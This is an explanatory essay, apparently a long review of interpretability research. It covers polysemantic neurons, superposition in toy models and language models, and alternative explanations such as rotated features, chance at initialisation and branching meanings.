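According to a footnote in the essay, the share of neurons with one job depends on the cut-off for weak activations, their depth in the model, the density of their subcircuits and what one views as "one thing". A neuron for Donald Trump, for instance, also activates weakly on MAGA hats. Whether the hats are an offshoot or a separate meaning depends on how finely one defines meanings, as does whether closely related idioms in two languages count as one job.

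Cammarata estimates that about 97% of the neurons in samples he has examined more closely are not arbitrary mixtures, counting only strong activations. He notes that these samples are small. The standard is also looser, because a neuron with two related functions meets it.

It isn't clear how to classify the violin neuron. It has one main function if "music" counts as one, but its response to tax law isn't related to music. Someone could include the neuron in the 90% by ignoring 5% of its activations, or leave it among those not yet understood.

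The result also depends on whether we count neurons or poles, which are half-neurons. A neuron whose positive pole responds to dogs and whose negative pole responds to tax law counts as two poles with one meaning each. If 90% of poles had one main meaning and the two poles of a neuron were independent, 81% of neurons would have one main meaning at each pole, but many of those neurons would still have two meanings in total.

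This is another reason not to compare the 90% directly with the 1.7% from 2023, which counts whole neurons. Cammarata's newer figure for GPT-2 XL, about 70% of a sample of 500, also counts whole neurons. Its sampling error is only about four percentage points either way, which is too small to explain the rise, but a stricter definition of "one main meaning" could easily change the figure by more than that.

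Cammarata doesn't think a single score is very important. He took the score out of a draft, then put it back because early reviewers felt lost without it.

### Objections to the estimate

Neel Nanda called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK. Several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him. He also complains that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, which is largely a disagreement about how specific a meaning must be. Two people could agree on all of the violin neuron's activations and still disagree about whether "music" is specific enough to count as one meaning.

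Nanda's other objection would apply even if researchers agreed on how finely to define features. Head Topics reports his view that a full understanding also has to explain how neurons connect to form circuits. Even an accurate list of what each neuron responds to doesn't explain those connections.

Chris Potts of Stanford University, another critic in MIT Technology Review's coverage, regards the essay as little more than a hunch and thinks it makes the underlying problems no easier (summarised in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor*, 2026). That seems a fair description of the October estimate, which rests on Cammarata's judgement of what counts as one job. It is less fair to Goodfire's work as a whole since November, when Tigges and colleagues published their ablation and their tests of descriptions, though those tests cover a single model.

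Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research organisation, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. He thinks the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. His figure and the 90% measure different things, so they don't directly contradict each other. A researcher could know the main function of nearly every neuron and still be unable to explain how the model writes a working program. There is also no agreed unit for measuring "inner workings", so Hilton's figure is probably best read as "almost nothing".

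Newsroom America reports that Cammarata accepts that some people have taken the claims too far, and that it remains open how much combinations of neurons matter. But he thinks arguing about the threshold for "one thing" misses the point, and that why things share a neuron matters much more. He would describe a neuron with two or three meanings as one neuron with a few *grouped* meanings, because the network treats them as similar.

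The reason different meanings share a neuron affects how far a description of that neuron can be trusted. If violins and orchestras share a neuron because the model treats them as similar, the next meaning found will probably be related to music, so an incomplete description is still a fair guide. If the neuron's meanings are arbitrary, the next one could be anything. Counting meanings doesn't distinguish these cases, since two related meanings and two arbitrary ones both count as two.

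The answer would become impossible to refute if every apparent mixture could be blamed on the observer. Cammarata writes, in another passage that thezvi quotes, that "polysemanticity is often more a claim about the observer than the neuron", meaning that nobody has found a good explanation yet. But he lists superposition, in which the mixture really is arbitrary, alongside bad tools and bad explanations as possible reasons for apparent polysemanticity. A proposed similarity still has to pass the same kind of test as the V shape, by predicting something that nobody has looked at yet.

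### Words with several meanings

The violin neuron activated on tax law five times, possibly because it responds partly to the word "instrument", whatever the word refers to. British tax law often mentions "statutory instruments". A rater who sorts activations by subject would record two unrelated meanings, even if the neuron was responding to the same word each time.

Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, measured how much this affects estimates of polysemanticity. They took 407 nouns and verbs with at least two clearly different meanings from SemCor, a collection of text in which people have marked the sense of each word. They then compared the neuron activations on a word in one sentence with those on a word in another, for pairs of sentences that shared the word, the meaning, both or neither. In this illustration the similarity scores are invented:

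| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | "bank" (money) and "bank" (money): 0.35 | "bank" (money) and "bank" (river): 0.30 |
| Different word | "bank" (money) and "lender": 0.15 | "bank" (money) and "teapot": 0.10 |

Sharing the word adds 0.20 to the similarity, and sharing the meaning adds only 0.05. Ait Hou and Hwa summarise the comparison in one ratio:

R = (same word only − same meaning only) / (both − neither)

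Here R is (0.30 − 0.15) / (0.35 − 0.10) = 0.6. If the word adds w, the meaning adds m, and the two effects add up, then R = (w − m)/(w + m). R is 1 when only the word matters, 0 when the two matter equally, and negative when the meaning matters more. The word's share of the total increase is (1 + R)/2, or 80% here.

In all nine models tested, which had 110 million to 70 billion parameters, activations were more similar for two uses of the same word with different meanings than for two synonyms. In the largest, LLaMA-2-70B, the average similarities were 0.117 and 0.076, and R was 0.45. On the additive assumption, the word accounts for a little under three quarters of the increase in similarity. In the small model GPT-2, R fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, so the word's share fell from about 87% to about 65%.

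Much of this is expected, since every "bank" starts out with the same vector. R is already 0.71 for GPT-2's starting vectors. It rises to 0.74 in the first layer, and Ait Hou and Hwa argue from this rise that the effect is not merely inherited from the starting vectors. But such a small rise is weak evidence, and R falls in the first layer of BERT and ELECTRA.

GPT-2 also reads only from left to right. In "the bank was muddy", it processes "bank" before it reaches "muddy", the word that shows which kind of bank is meant. Some of the overlap therefore reflects missing information rather than a fault in the neurons. BERT and ELECTRA can use the words on both sides, and both reached a lower minimum of R than GPT-2.

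### How much the word form inflates the count

Shared words account for much of the apparent evidence of polysemanticity in text chosen for its ambiguous words, but the study doesn't show that they account for most polysemantic neurons. In this text, among neurons that a standard measure flags as polysemantic, about 57% of the pairs of inputs that activate the same neuron share a word. When Ait Hou and Hwa corrected the scores in GPT-2 for shared words, only 6.5% to 10.4% of the flagged neurons lost the label. They call the correction conservative because it covers only the 50 neurons that detect each word most reliably.

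Ait Hou and Hwa compared each neuron's average activation on the two meanings of a word, and divided the difference by the usual spread of its activations. They call a neuron *sense-selective* for a word if the result is above 2, and *sense-blind* if it is below 0.5 and the neuron is reasonably active. Under 1% of GPT-2's neurons were sense-selective. GPT-2 favoured words that fit the correct meaning 73% of the time, and removing sense-selective neurons lowered this by 8 percentage points, compared with less than 1 point for sense-blind neurons.

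A sense-blind neuron does not necessarily detect one particular word, because it may respond to nearly everything. Classifiers could identify the word from sense-blind neurons about 85% of the time, but they did about equally well with sense-selective or random neurons, so information about the word is spread across the layer.

The same problem affects the learned dictionaries that many researchers use instead of neurons. Ait Hou and Hwa found that 18% to 36% of the dictionary items active on ambiguous words were sense-blind, and a dictionary four times as large gave similar results. One item responded about equally to both meanings of 232 different words, including "foot", "church" and "kick". An automated tool had labelled it as intensifying adjectives and adverbs describing sound or scale, yet it was active on 47.5% of the inputs. They treat it as an example of an item that encodes word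 form. But an item active on almost half of all inputs doesn't seem to be about any particular word, so it is better evidence that the automated label is wrong than that the item detects particular words.

A neuron that responds to every use of "bank" may have one meaning or several, depending on what the description is for. "The word 'bank'" is a short and accurate description of what activates it. Ait Hou and Hwa argue only that such a neuron shouldn't count as evidence that the model has squeezed two unrelated concepts into one neuron. They don't deny that it may be useful to the model.

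The difference matters more to someone who wants to change a model's output about lenders without affecting its output about rivers. Ait Hou and Hwa tried this with ROME, a method for editing facts stored in a model's weights. When they confined the edits to sense-selective neurons, a score for how well the edits affected only the intended meaning rose from 0.519 to 0.540. The gain is small but statistically significant, and for such edits it makes sense to count the two meanings of "bank" separately.

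## How a layer can store more features than it has neurons

A layer with 4,096 neurons can represent 4,096 features with one neuron each. If the model represents more features than that, some features have to share neurons, and a neuron shared by two unrelated features will respond to both. Representing more features than neurons is called superposition. It can work, even though 5 numbers can't in general determine 20, because most features are absent from most inputs, so the layer rarely has to store many at once.

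### The toy model

In 2022 Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in a network small enough to inspect completely. Its input is a list f of n made-up features. Each feature is 0 with a fixed probability, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into d numbers, where d is smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild it:

h = Wf

f′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

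The matrix W has one column w_i for each feature, which is that feature's direction. The hidden vector h is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the value of its feature. To estimate feature i, the network takes the dot product of w_i and h, adds a bias b_i, and replaces a negative result with zero. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by an importance I_i for each feature:

L = Σ I_i (f_i − f′_i)²

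In one experiment, the network had 20 features and 5 dimensions, and each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before. When every feature was always present, the network stored only the five most important ones, each separately. As the features became sparser, it stored more of them, in overlapping directions. The less important features began to overlap first. The overlapping features initially formed *antipodal pairs*, two features in exactly opposite directions, and later more complicated arrangements. Without the final ReLU, the network stored only five features, however sparse they were.

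Storing an extra feature reduces the error on that feature but adds error to any features whose directions overlap with its own. In the linear version, the added error always cancels the gain. The ReLU removes negative errors on absent features, so the gain can exceed the added error.

### Two features in one number

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest case, two independent features stored in one dimension as an antipodal pair. Their features are either 0 or 1. The version here uses values spread evenly between 0 and 1, as in the toy model. The hidden number is h = f₁ − f₂, and the network estimates f₁ as ReLU(h) and f₂ as ReLU(−h):

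| f₁ | f₂ | h | Estimate of f₁ | Estimate of f₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

The estimates are exact unless both features are present. When both are, each estimate is too low by the smaller of the two values, here 0.6.

Suppose each feature is present with probability p. Both are present with probability p², and the square of the smaller value then averages 1/6, so the mean squared error on each feature is p²/6. The variance of each feature is p/3 − p²/4. The share of the variance that the estimate recovers is therefore

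R² = 1 − (p²/6)/(p/3 − p²/4) = 1 − 2p/(4 − 3p)

If two features are each present 1% of the time, both are present on one input in 10,000, and the network recovers about 99.5% of the variance. The recovered variance falls to 60% if each feature is present half the time, since both are then present on one input in four.

A linear readout does much worse. It has to estimate f₁ as a multiple of h plus a constant, and half of the variance of h comes from f₂. It can therefore recover at most half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are. Giving f₁ a larger weight in h would let the readout recover a larger share of f₁'s variance and a smaller share of f₂'s, but the two shares would still add up to 100%.

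Sharing helps only if collisions cause less error than leaving a feature out. The network could instead store f₁ exactly and always output the average of f₂. If the features are equally important, the total error would then be p/3 − p²/4, compared with p²/3 for sharing, so sharing is better when p is below 4/7, or about 57%. If p is 1%, sharing is still better when the second feature is only about 0.5% as important as the first. If p is 50%, the second feature has to be at least two-thirds as important.

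Elhage and colleagues trained networks of this size over a grid of sparsity and importance levels. Each network either left out the second feature, stored it in an antipodal pair with the first, or dedicated the dimension to it, with sharp transitions between these outcomes.

### Near-orthogonal directions and interference

With two dimensions, three features can have directions 120° apart, so the dot product of any two is −1/2. If only the first feature is present, with value 1, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, so the result is exact. If two features are present with value 1, each has a reading of 0.5. If all three are present with value 1, their directions cancel and h is zero, as it is when none are present, so no readout can distinguish these two inputs.

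*Interference* is the error that other features add to the reading of a feature. If the network writes feature j along w_j and reads feature i along v_i, then feature j adds (v_i·w_j)f_j to the reading of feature i. In the toy model the reading and writing directions are the same, but they don't have to be. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, give an example with the features "cat" and "happy". Suppose a model writes "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (1, 1). These directions overlap, but the model can read "cat" along (1, −1) and "happy" along (0, 1) without interference. Choosing different reading directions can remove all interference only if there are at least as many dimensions as features.

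The overlap between two feature directions can be small. Two random unit vectors in 4,096 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 1/64, or 0.016. The number of *near-orthogonal* directions, meaning directions whose overlaps all stay below a fixed limit, that can fit in a space grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. These directions provide most of the room for superposition.

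A feature's *capacity* measures how much of a dimension it has to itself:

C_i = ‖w_i‖⁴ / Σ_j (w_i·w_j)²

The sum includes the feature's overlap with itself. A feature that overlaps with no others therefore has a capacity of 1, and more overlap means less capacity. The capacities can't add up to more than the number of dimensions. In these arrangements from the toy model, they use up all of it:

| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Capacity of each |
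|---|---|---|---|
| Antipodal pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |

In a larger toy model, with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, Elhage and colleagues found features clustered at these fractions. They suspected this neat geometry was partly a quirk of the toy model. Capacity describes only the directions, not how accurately a particular readout recovers a feature or whether the model uses it.

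### Which features share

Unlike the features in these examples, features in language are not independent. When Elhage and colleagues made some features tend to occur together, the network stored them in orthogonal directions if it had room. With less room it put them side by side, and with even less it merged them into one. Features that never occurred together tended to be stored in directions that interfere with each other, often opposite ones, which makes sense because the features are never active at the same time.

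If language models do the same, superposition should often put things that rarely appear in the same text, such as poodles and invoices, into one neuron. Overlap between related features can also be useful. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", which can support each other's readings if their directions are similar. This overlap is a disadvantage for unusual combinations, such as Christmas in July.

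The hidden numbers in the toy model so far are arbitrary coordinates, like those of the residual stream, so they don't correspond to neurons. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained another version with a ReLU on the hidden layer, which turns the hidden numbers into neurons. With 10 features and 5 neurons, the neurons were monosemantic when features were common. As features became sparser, more neurons became polysemantic, and some networks contained both kinds. This connects superposition to the neurons in earlier sections.

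### How much width a readout needs

Suppose a layer stores n features, of which at most k are present at once. The number of neurons the layer needs depends mostly on k and on how the model reads the features.

In a layer with 4,096 dimensions and random feature directions, each other feature present with value 1 typically adds or subtracts about 1/64 from the reading of a given feature. If 64 other features are present and the signs of their contributions are random, the contributions mostly cancel, and their total is typically about √64/64, or 1/8. In the worst case, all 64 contributions have the same sign and total about 1, which is as large as the reading of a feature that is present. If k other features are present, the layer's width must grow in proportion to k to keep the typical error constant, and in proportion to k² to keep the worst-case error constant.

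The formal results follow this pattern, if we ignore constants and the dependence on how much error is acceptable:

| Readout | What it has to handle | Width that is enough |
|---|---|---|
| One linear map | Every combination of k features | k² log n |
| One linear map | A typical case, with random directions | k log n |
| Sparse optimisation | Every combination of k features | k log(n/k) |

Garg and colleagues proved the first result and showed that no linear map can do much better. The second result is Vompa's, and the third is a classical result from compressed sensing, the study of how to recover a sparse list from a few measurements. Sparse optimisation searches for a small set of features that together add up to h, rather than reading each feature separately, so it can account for the interference between them.

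A neuron in the next layer can't run a search like that because it only takes one linear reading and applies a nonlinearity. Garg and colleagues show that the nonlinearity doesn't remove the nearly quadratic scaling. This is consistent with the two-feature example, where the ReLU helped enormously on average but still failed on the worst input, with both features present. Vompa points out that a transformer could in principle carry out a search over several layers, which would let it store features more densely than a linear readout can recover.

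By Vompa's formula, for a million features with 50 present at once, a width of about 7,600 is enough to keep every error below 0.5 in 99% of cases, if there is no other noise. For a billion features, about 10,400 is enough. Increasing the total number of features a thousandfold therefore adds only 36% to the width, while having 100 present instead of 50 doubles it. Garg and colleagues' construction, which has to work for every combination of 50 from a million, uses a width of about 550,000. The proofs show that these widths are sufficient, but smaller ones might also work.

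The typical case is probably closer to what a language model needs, since errors on combinations that almost never occur do little harm. But Vompa assumes that the directions are random and unrelated to which features occur together. Training presumably arranges them less randomly, which could reduce or increase the interference.

How finely features are defined also affects n, the total number of features, and k, the number active at once. If "poodle", "beagle" and other breeds replace "dog", n rises but k doesn't, because a given dog still activates one feature. The layer then needs only slightly more width. If the model keeps "animal" and "dog" as well as the breeds, one poodle activates three features, which increases the required width much more. Nobody knows what n and k are for a real model, partly because nobody has settled what counts as a feature.

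### Why computing costs more than storing

A layer also has to produce new features from the ones it reads. For example, it might combine "the previous word was *social*" and "this word is *security*" into a feature for the phrase "social security". This is a logical AND, since the output should be active only if both inputs are.

Elhage and colleagues tested a simpler computation, the absolute value of each feature. The obvious method uses two ReLU neurons per feature, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). When the features were sparse, networks with fewer neurons than features learned to share neurons between features. Shi and colleagues describe one way this worked: when a feature wrongly activated an unrelated output, another neuron pushed that output below zero, and the final ReLU set it to zero.

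In general, though, computing needs much more width. Adler and Shavit (2024), whose result Shi and colleagues review, consider networks that have to compute n different ANDs in any specified order. The weights have to encode that order. The number of bits needed to specify one of the n! possible orders grows as n log n, and is about 18.5 million when n is a million. A network of width d with a fixed number of layers has roughly d² weights, each holding a fixed number of bits, so d has to grow at least as fast as √(n log n).

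The width needed to store n features, with a fixed number present at once, grows only as log n. Going from 10,000 features to a million multiplies this width by 1.5, but it multiplies the lower bound on the width needed for computing by about 12. That bound applies to an architecture that must be able to compute any member of the family. One particular function could need far fewer neurons, especially if it is regular. Hänni and colleagues (2024), also reviewed by Shi and colleagues, designed a layer that computes the AND of every pair of features with relatively few neurons. Each neuron is thoroughly polysemantic, because it reads a random subset of the features and activates when at least two of them are present. The readout detects a particular pair by averaging the neurons connected to both features.

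It is less clear that training finds such solutions. Shi and colleagues recount a dispute over networks with 50 neurons that had to compute the ReLU of each of 100 sparse features. Braun and colleagues (2025) reported a lower error than a network would get by computing 50 features perfectly and ignoring the rest, which suggested that features were sharing neurons. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) then showed that the task also contained a linear mixture of the features, and that the advantage disappeared when the mixture was removed. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) trained a network without the mixture, it computed half the features and ignored the others.

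They did get features to share neurons when they replaced the squared error with the error's fourth power, which penalizes large errors more heavily. Each feature then used 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. So sparse features and a squared error are enough for a toy network to *store* features in superposition, but in this task they weren't enough for it to *compute* in superposition. Language models are trained with yet another loss, so neither result carries over to them directly.

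Interference also makes the weights harder to interpret. If two features overlap, a weight that serves one will also appear to connect the other to later parts of the model, even if that connection does nothing useful. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) describes these spurious connections as a central obstacle to explaining how a model works in general, rather than on a single example.

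### Evidence from language models

The toy model shows that superposition is possible and that training can produce it. It does not establish whether real language models rely on superposition, which Barez and colleagues still call a hypothesis.

The clearest case is at the model's output. GPT-2 Small scores each of 50,257 tokens from a vector of 768 numbers, so the directions for different tokens must overlap. If each token counts as a feature, there are far more features than dimensions. Liu and colleagues (2025), in work that Shi and colleagues review, predicted from a toy model that interference would make the loss fall in proportion to 1/width. In open language models, they found that it fell roughly as 1/width^0.91. This is a good match, but other explanations could give a similar exponent. They also measured overlap only at the output, and the result is weak evidence about MLP neurons.

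The best-known early evidence about neurons comes from *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* by Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023). They trained *sparse probes*, which are classifiers that take only a few neurons as input, to detect over 100 features in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The features included 21 compound words, such as "social security" and "prime factors", that mean something different from their parts.

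For each compound word, there were single neurons that separated it almost perfectly from other phrases containing one of its words. On a wider range of text, the same neurons also activated on a huge variety of unrelated phrases. One neuron's top examples were a poor guide to this variety, since 16 of the top 20 in a sample of 10 billion tokens were German words beginning with "Schönhe".

Gurnee and colleagues then looked at three neurons in the same layer that all activated on "social security". Each also activated on other things, sometimes more strongly, but these mostly differed between neurons. The sum of the three activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other phrase they observed. As expected under superposition, the neurons identified the feature as a group, although none did so alone.

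Phrases also suit this kind of storage. Only one two-word phrase can end at a given token, so the features for these phrases are never active at the same token. In the width bounds, the number of features, n, is very large, and the number active at once, k, is 1.

A second piece of evidence comes from the weights. A neuron that detects features in superposition should have large input weights and a large negative bias, so that it doesn't activate when interference is weak. In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues found this pattern mainly in early layers, and concluded that the first quarter of the MLP layers uses much more superposition than the rest. In middle layers they found neurons that seemed to respond to a single context, such as French text. Removing the French neuron from the smallest model raised the loss on French by 8% and hardly changed the loss on other text.

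The "social security" probe shows that the phrase can be read from three neurons, but not that later layers add up the same three. It also doesn't prove that the model learned to represent the phrase, because Hänni and colleagues proved that suitable random MLP layers already make the AND of any pair of features readable. Finding the phrase in only three neurons is more impressive than finding it spread across a whole random layer, but the researchers had thousands of neurons to choose from.

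Gurnee and colleagues note that a feature that needs several neurons may be a combination of simpler features rather than one feature in superposition. For example, a model could represent "living female footballer" with separate neurons for "living", "female" and "football". A probe for it would need all three neurons, even though each had only one meaning. This explanation seems less likely for "social security", because its three neurons also respond to unrelated phrases.

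### Interference between unrelated features

If features share directions, changing one should affect unrelated features. Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025) tested this in Pythia-70M and GPT-2 Small in *Signal in the Noise*. They used *latents* in place of the models' true features, which they didn't know. Latents are the items of a dictionary learned by a sparse autoencoder, and each has a direction in the model's activations. Each dictionary had 32,768 latents.

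They measured interference between two latents by the cosine of the angle between their directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for orthogonal ones. To measure how related the meanings were, they had GPT-4o-mini describe each latent and compared the descriptions with a text-embedding model. They grouped latents with similar descriptions and paired only latents from different groups. They repeated this with four cut-offs for how similar two descriptions could be and still count as unrelated.

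The experiment used 480 target latents from GPT-2 Small and 180 from Pythia-70M. For each target, Gong and colleagues picked unrelated latents whose interference with it ranged from almost none to a cosine above 0.4. They added each unrelated latent's direction to the activations and checked whether the model's next-token predictions moved towards words associated with the target.

They did, and the effect was larger for pairs with more interference, even after the researchers controlled for similarity of meaning. The effect was generally much weaker in GPT-2 Small than in Pythia-70M.

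Some of this follows from geometry alone. If two directions have a cosine of 0.4, adding 10 units of one also adds 4 units along the other, so some effect on the output is to be expected. The experiment confirms that overlaps between seemingly unrelated latents matter when someone pushes on the latents, but the researchers tuned the size of the push over a range of −20 to 20. It doesn't show how much interference occurs on ordinary text, where a later layer may filter most of it out. As the "cat" and "happy" example shows, two writing directions can overlap without disturbing the reading of either.

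Another result fits the interference account less well. Gong and colleagues also steered the models with gradients computed from the unrelated latents' top tokens. The effects were roughly ten times larger but depended much less on how strongly the latents interfered. Steering along the target's own gradient even had a smaller effect than steering along the gradients of unrelated latents. Overlap between the latents therefore doesn't seem to explain most of these larger effects.

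Gong and colleagues then took pairs that interfered in both small models and used them to steer Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B and Gemma-2-9B, with some success. If unrelated features shared directions at random, we would have little reason to expect the same pairs to matter in different models, so they conclude that polysemanticity isn't purely random. The result is still compatible with superposition, because which features share a direction in the toy model depends partly on how they occur together, and different language models learn from similar text. Some of the "unrelated" pairs may also have a connection that the descriptions missed.

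The study can't show whether there are more features than dimensions, because the dictionary size of 32,768 latents was a design choice and a latent may not match any feature the model uses.

### How much polysemanticity superposition explains

Elhage and colleagues predicted less superposition in mixture-of-experts models, which could help test the theory. Most neurons in these models are switched off on any given token, so dedicating a neuron to one feature takes less compute. Shi and colleagues found no direct test of this prediction. Herbst, Wermter and Lee found that expert neurons are less polysemantic, which fits the prediction, but the router's sorting of tokens could also explain their result.

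Polysemantic neurons alone don't show that a layer uses superposition, because they can also arise in a network with enough neurons for every feature. Shi and colleagues report that nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained model comes from superposition and how much from other causes. Measuring this would require knowing the model's features and their directions, which are given in a toy model but have to be estimated in a language model. The estimated number of features depends on how finely the researcher defines them. A layer with 4,096 neurons has enough for every feature if the model represents 3,000 broad subjects, but is in superposition if it represents 30,000 narrow ones.

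## Other reasons a neuron has several meanings

Even in a layer with enough neurons for each feature to have its own, the feature directions may not line up with individual neurons, or the same neuron may have come to represent two features by chance early in training. A neuron's meaning can also extend step by step from one concept to the next, and the network's design affects how easy its neurons are to interpret. These explanations lead to different predictions, so researchers can in principle distinguish them from superposition.

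### Rotated features

Consider a layer with two neurons and two features, "dogs" and "tax law". The layer could store each feature on its own neuron, but it could also store both at 45 degrees to the neurons, using this matrix:

| | Dogs | Tax law |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| Neuron 2 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

A neuron's activation is the sum of each feature's value multiplied by that feature's number in the neuron's row. If a feature has the value 1 when present and 0 when absent, text about dogs gives the two neurons activations of 0.71 and 0.71, and text about tax law gives them −0.71 and 0.71. Both neurons are polysemantic because each one's activation depends on both features.

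But the two columns, which are the directions of the features, are at right angles, so a later layer can recover each feature exactly by taking the dot product of its column with the activations. This works even for text about both subjects, where the activations are 0 and 1.41 and both dot products are 1. The antipodal pair in the toy model fails on this kind of input. Shi and colleagues therefore don't count rotated features as superposition, no matter how polysemantic the neurons look.

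A nonlinearity usually makes this arrangement less likely. A ReLU would replace the −0.71 with zero, and text about tax law would then look like an equal mixture of dogs and tax law. Gated neurons can have negative activations, so they can avoid this error.

Training can still leave features mixed, because it often ends at a good solution rather than the best one. The essay *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* points out that sparse features make this more likely. If a mixture causes errors only when two rare features occur together, separating them would reduce the training loss very little.

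Mixing can also be part of the computation. For any two numbers,

xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4

ReLU neurons can't multiply x by y directly, but several together can approximate the square of a number with straight line segments. A layer can therefore approximate the product from the squares of x + y and x − y, using some neurons that read x + y and others that read x − y. The essay's example is a network with four neurons trained to multiply two numbers. Someone who varied x and y separately would find neurons that respond to both, even though there are more neurons than inputs. One could reply that x + y and x − y are the real features, which would make the neurons monosemantic.

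The essay does not demonstrate polysemanticity without superposition in a real model, and according to the essay, superposition probably causes a substantial share of the polysemanticity researchers see. To demonstrate rotation, someone would have to find a new set of coordinates, all at right angles and each monosemantic. No such set exists if the layer represents more features than it has neurons.

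### Chance at the start of training

A network's weights are random before training, so one neuron may happen to be the best match for both dogs and aeroplanes. Training may then strengthen both connections. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues propose this as an alternative origin for polysemantic neurons in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (2024). *Incidental polysemanticity*, a preliminary report on the project, works out the mechanism in a small network.

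The network has n features and m neurons, where m is at least n. Each input contains only one feature, and the network rebuilds it much as the toy model does. The main addition is a penalty of λ times the sum of the absolute activations, which favours storing each feature on few neurons. Let W_i be the list of feature i's weights on the m neurons. Ignoring a constant factor and interference from other features, training changes the weight on neuron k at the rate

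(1 − ‖W_i‖²)W_ik − λ sign(W_ik)

The first term increases a weight in proportion to its size, while the second shrinks every weight by the same amount. A weight grows only if its absolute value is above λ/(1 − ‖W_i‖²). If λ is 0.01 and ‖W_i‖² is 0.9, this threshold is 0.1, so a weight of 0.15 grows and a weight of 0.05 shrinks. As the list becomes sparser, ‖W_i‖² gets closer to 1 and the threshold rises, until only one weight is left, usually the one that was largest at the start.

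Two features have a 1/m chance of having their largest starting weights on the same neuron. If those weights have the same sign, the features interfere and at least one of them loses its place on the neuron. If the signs are opposite, the interference is negative and the output ReLU removes it, so both features can stay. There are about n²/2 pairs of features, and half the collisions have opposite signs, so the expected number of polysemantic neurons is about

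n²/(4m)

For 256 features, the formula gives 64 polysemantic neurons in a network with 256 neurons and 4 in a network with 4,096. It was fairly accurate for the networks the team trained across this range of widths.

By this formula, at most a quarter of neurons are polysemantic by chance when there is a neuron for every feature, so chance couldn't explain a layer in which most neurons have unrelated meanings. Counting poles would miss the neurons that are polysemantic by chance, because their two features have opposite signs.

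The network is unrealistic in ways that may matter. A commenter on the report objected that no input contains two features, and predicted that polysemanticity would fall sharply if features sometimes occurred together. The team replied that most unrelated features rarely occur together, but agreed that this was worth testing. The penalty on activations is also uncommon in practice, and the team hadn't checked whether ordinary nonlinearities have the same effect. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* mentions noise during training as another possible source of polysemanticity. For example, dropout randomly switches neurons off, which may lead a network to store features redundantly.

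Separate evidence suggests that a network's initial parameters affect how polysemantic its neurons become. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022), networks that began training with negative biases ended up about as monosemantic as the best network trained with a penalty on activations, and their loss was no worse. If those networks had needed polysemantic neurons to represent all their features, making the neurons more monosemantic should have increased the loss.

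A layer doesn't need superposition once it has as many neurons as features, but features sharing a neuron by chance becomes rare only when the number of neurons approaches the square of the number of features. Chance should also leave some neurons without a feature. If 256 features are spread over 256 neurons and 64 of the neurons hold two features each, about 64 others must hold none.

*Incidental polysemanticity* also suggests a way to separate two features that share a neuron. Someone could copy the neuron, halve the outgoing weights of both copies so that the layer's output stays the same, add a little noise to the incoming weights, and continue training. Each copy might then come to represent a different one of the two features. This would not show that the sharing was incidental, because copying adds a neuron, and the copies might also separate under superposition. Removing an idle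 neuron at the same time would keep the width constant.

Another test is to retrain the network from new random weights. If chance decides which features share a neuron, retraining should change the pairings. Chance alone does not easily explain the interfering pairs that Gong and colleagues carried over from small language models to larger ones.

Superposition also predicts that sharing depends on how important the features are. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) analysed this in another toy model. As Shi and colleagues summarise the result, features of intermediate importance can share dimensions if their kurtosis is above 3, the value for a normal distribution. Below 3, each feature gets either a whole dimension or none. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of a feature's value divided by the square of its average squared value, and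 it rises as a feature becomes sparser. A feature that is absent 99% of the time and otherwise normally distributed around zero has a kurtosis of 300. There is no obvious reason for chance collisions to depend on importance and kurtosis in this way.

### Meanings that branch

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining apparent polysemanticity to what he calls *recursive generalization*. A neuron starts with one meaning and gains related ones, which lead to others in turn. One neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself". Each step makes sense, since "diy" contains "iy" and stands for "do it yourself". But "do it yourself" doesn't contain "iy", so someone who saw only the first and last meanings would probably call the neuron polysemantic.

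The idea dates from a 2021 paper that Cammarata worked on before he had watched neurons develop during training. He has since watched them, and says the pattern holds everywhere he has looked. He also retrained the original InceptionV1 and followed the least readable neurons he could find. He reports that these had also grown to include reasonable, neighbouring meanings.

This explanation predicts that copies of the model saved during training will show the neuron responding to "diy" before "do it yourself", and that each new meaning will be close to one the neuron already has. Under superposition, a neuron that responds to "poodle" could start responding to "invoice" without acquiring any related meanings in between. Checking the order matters because it is easy to invent a link between two meanings afterwards, as with the V shape shared by cats and cars. A good control would be to randomly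 pair meanings from different neurons and see how often a judge finds an equally convincing chain.

### Retraining an image model

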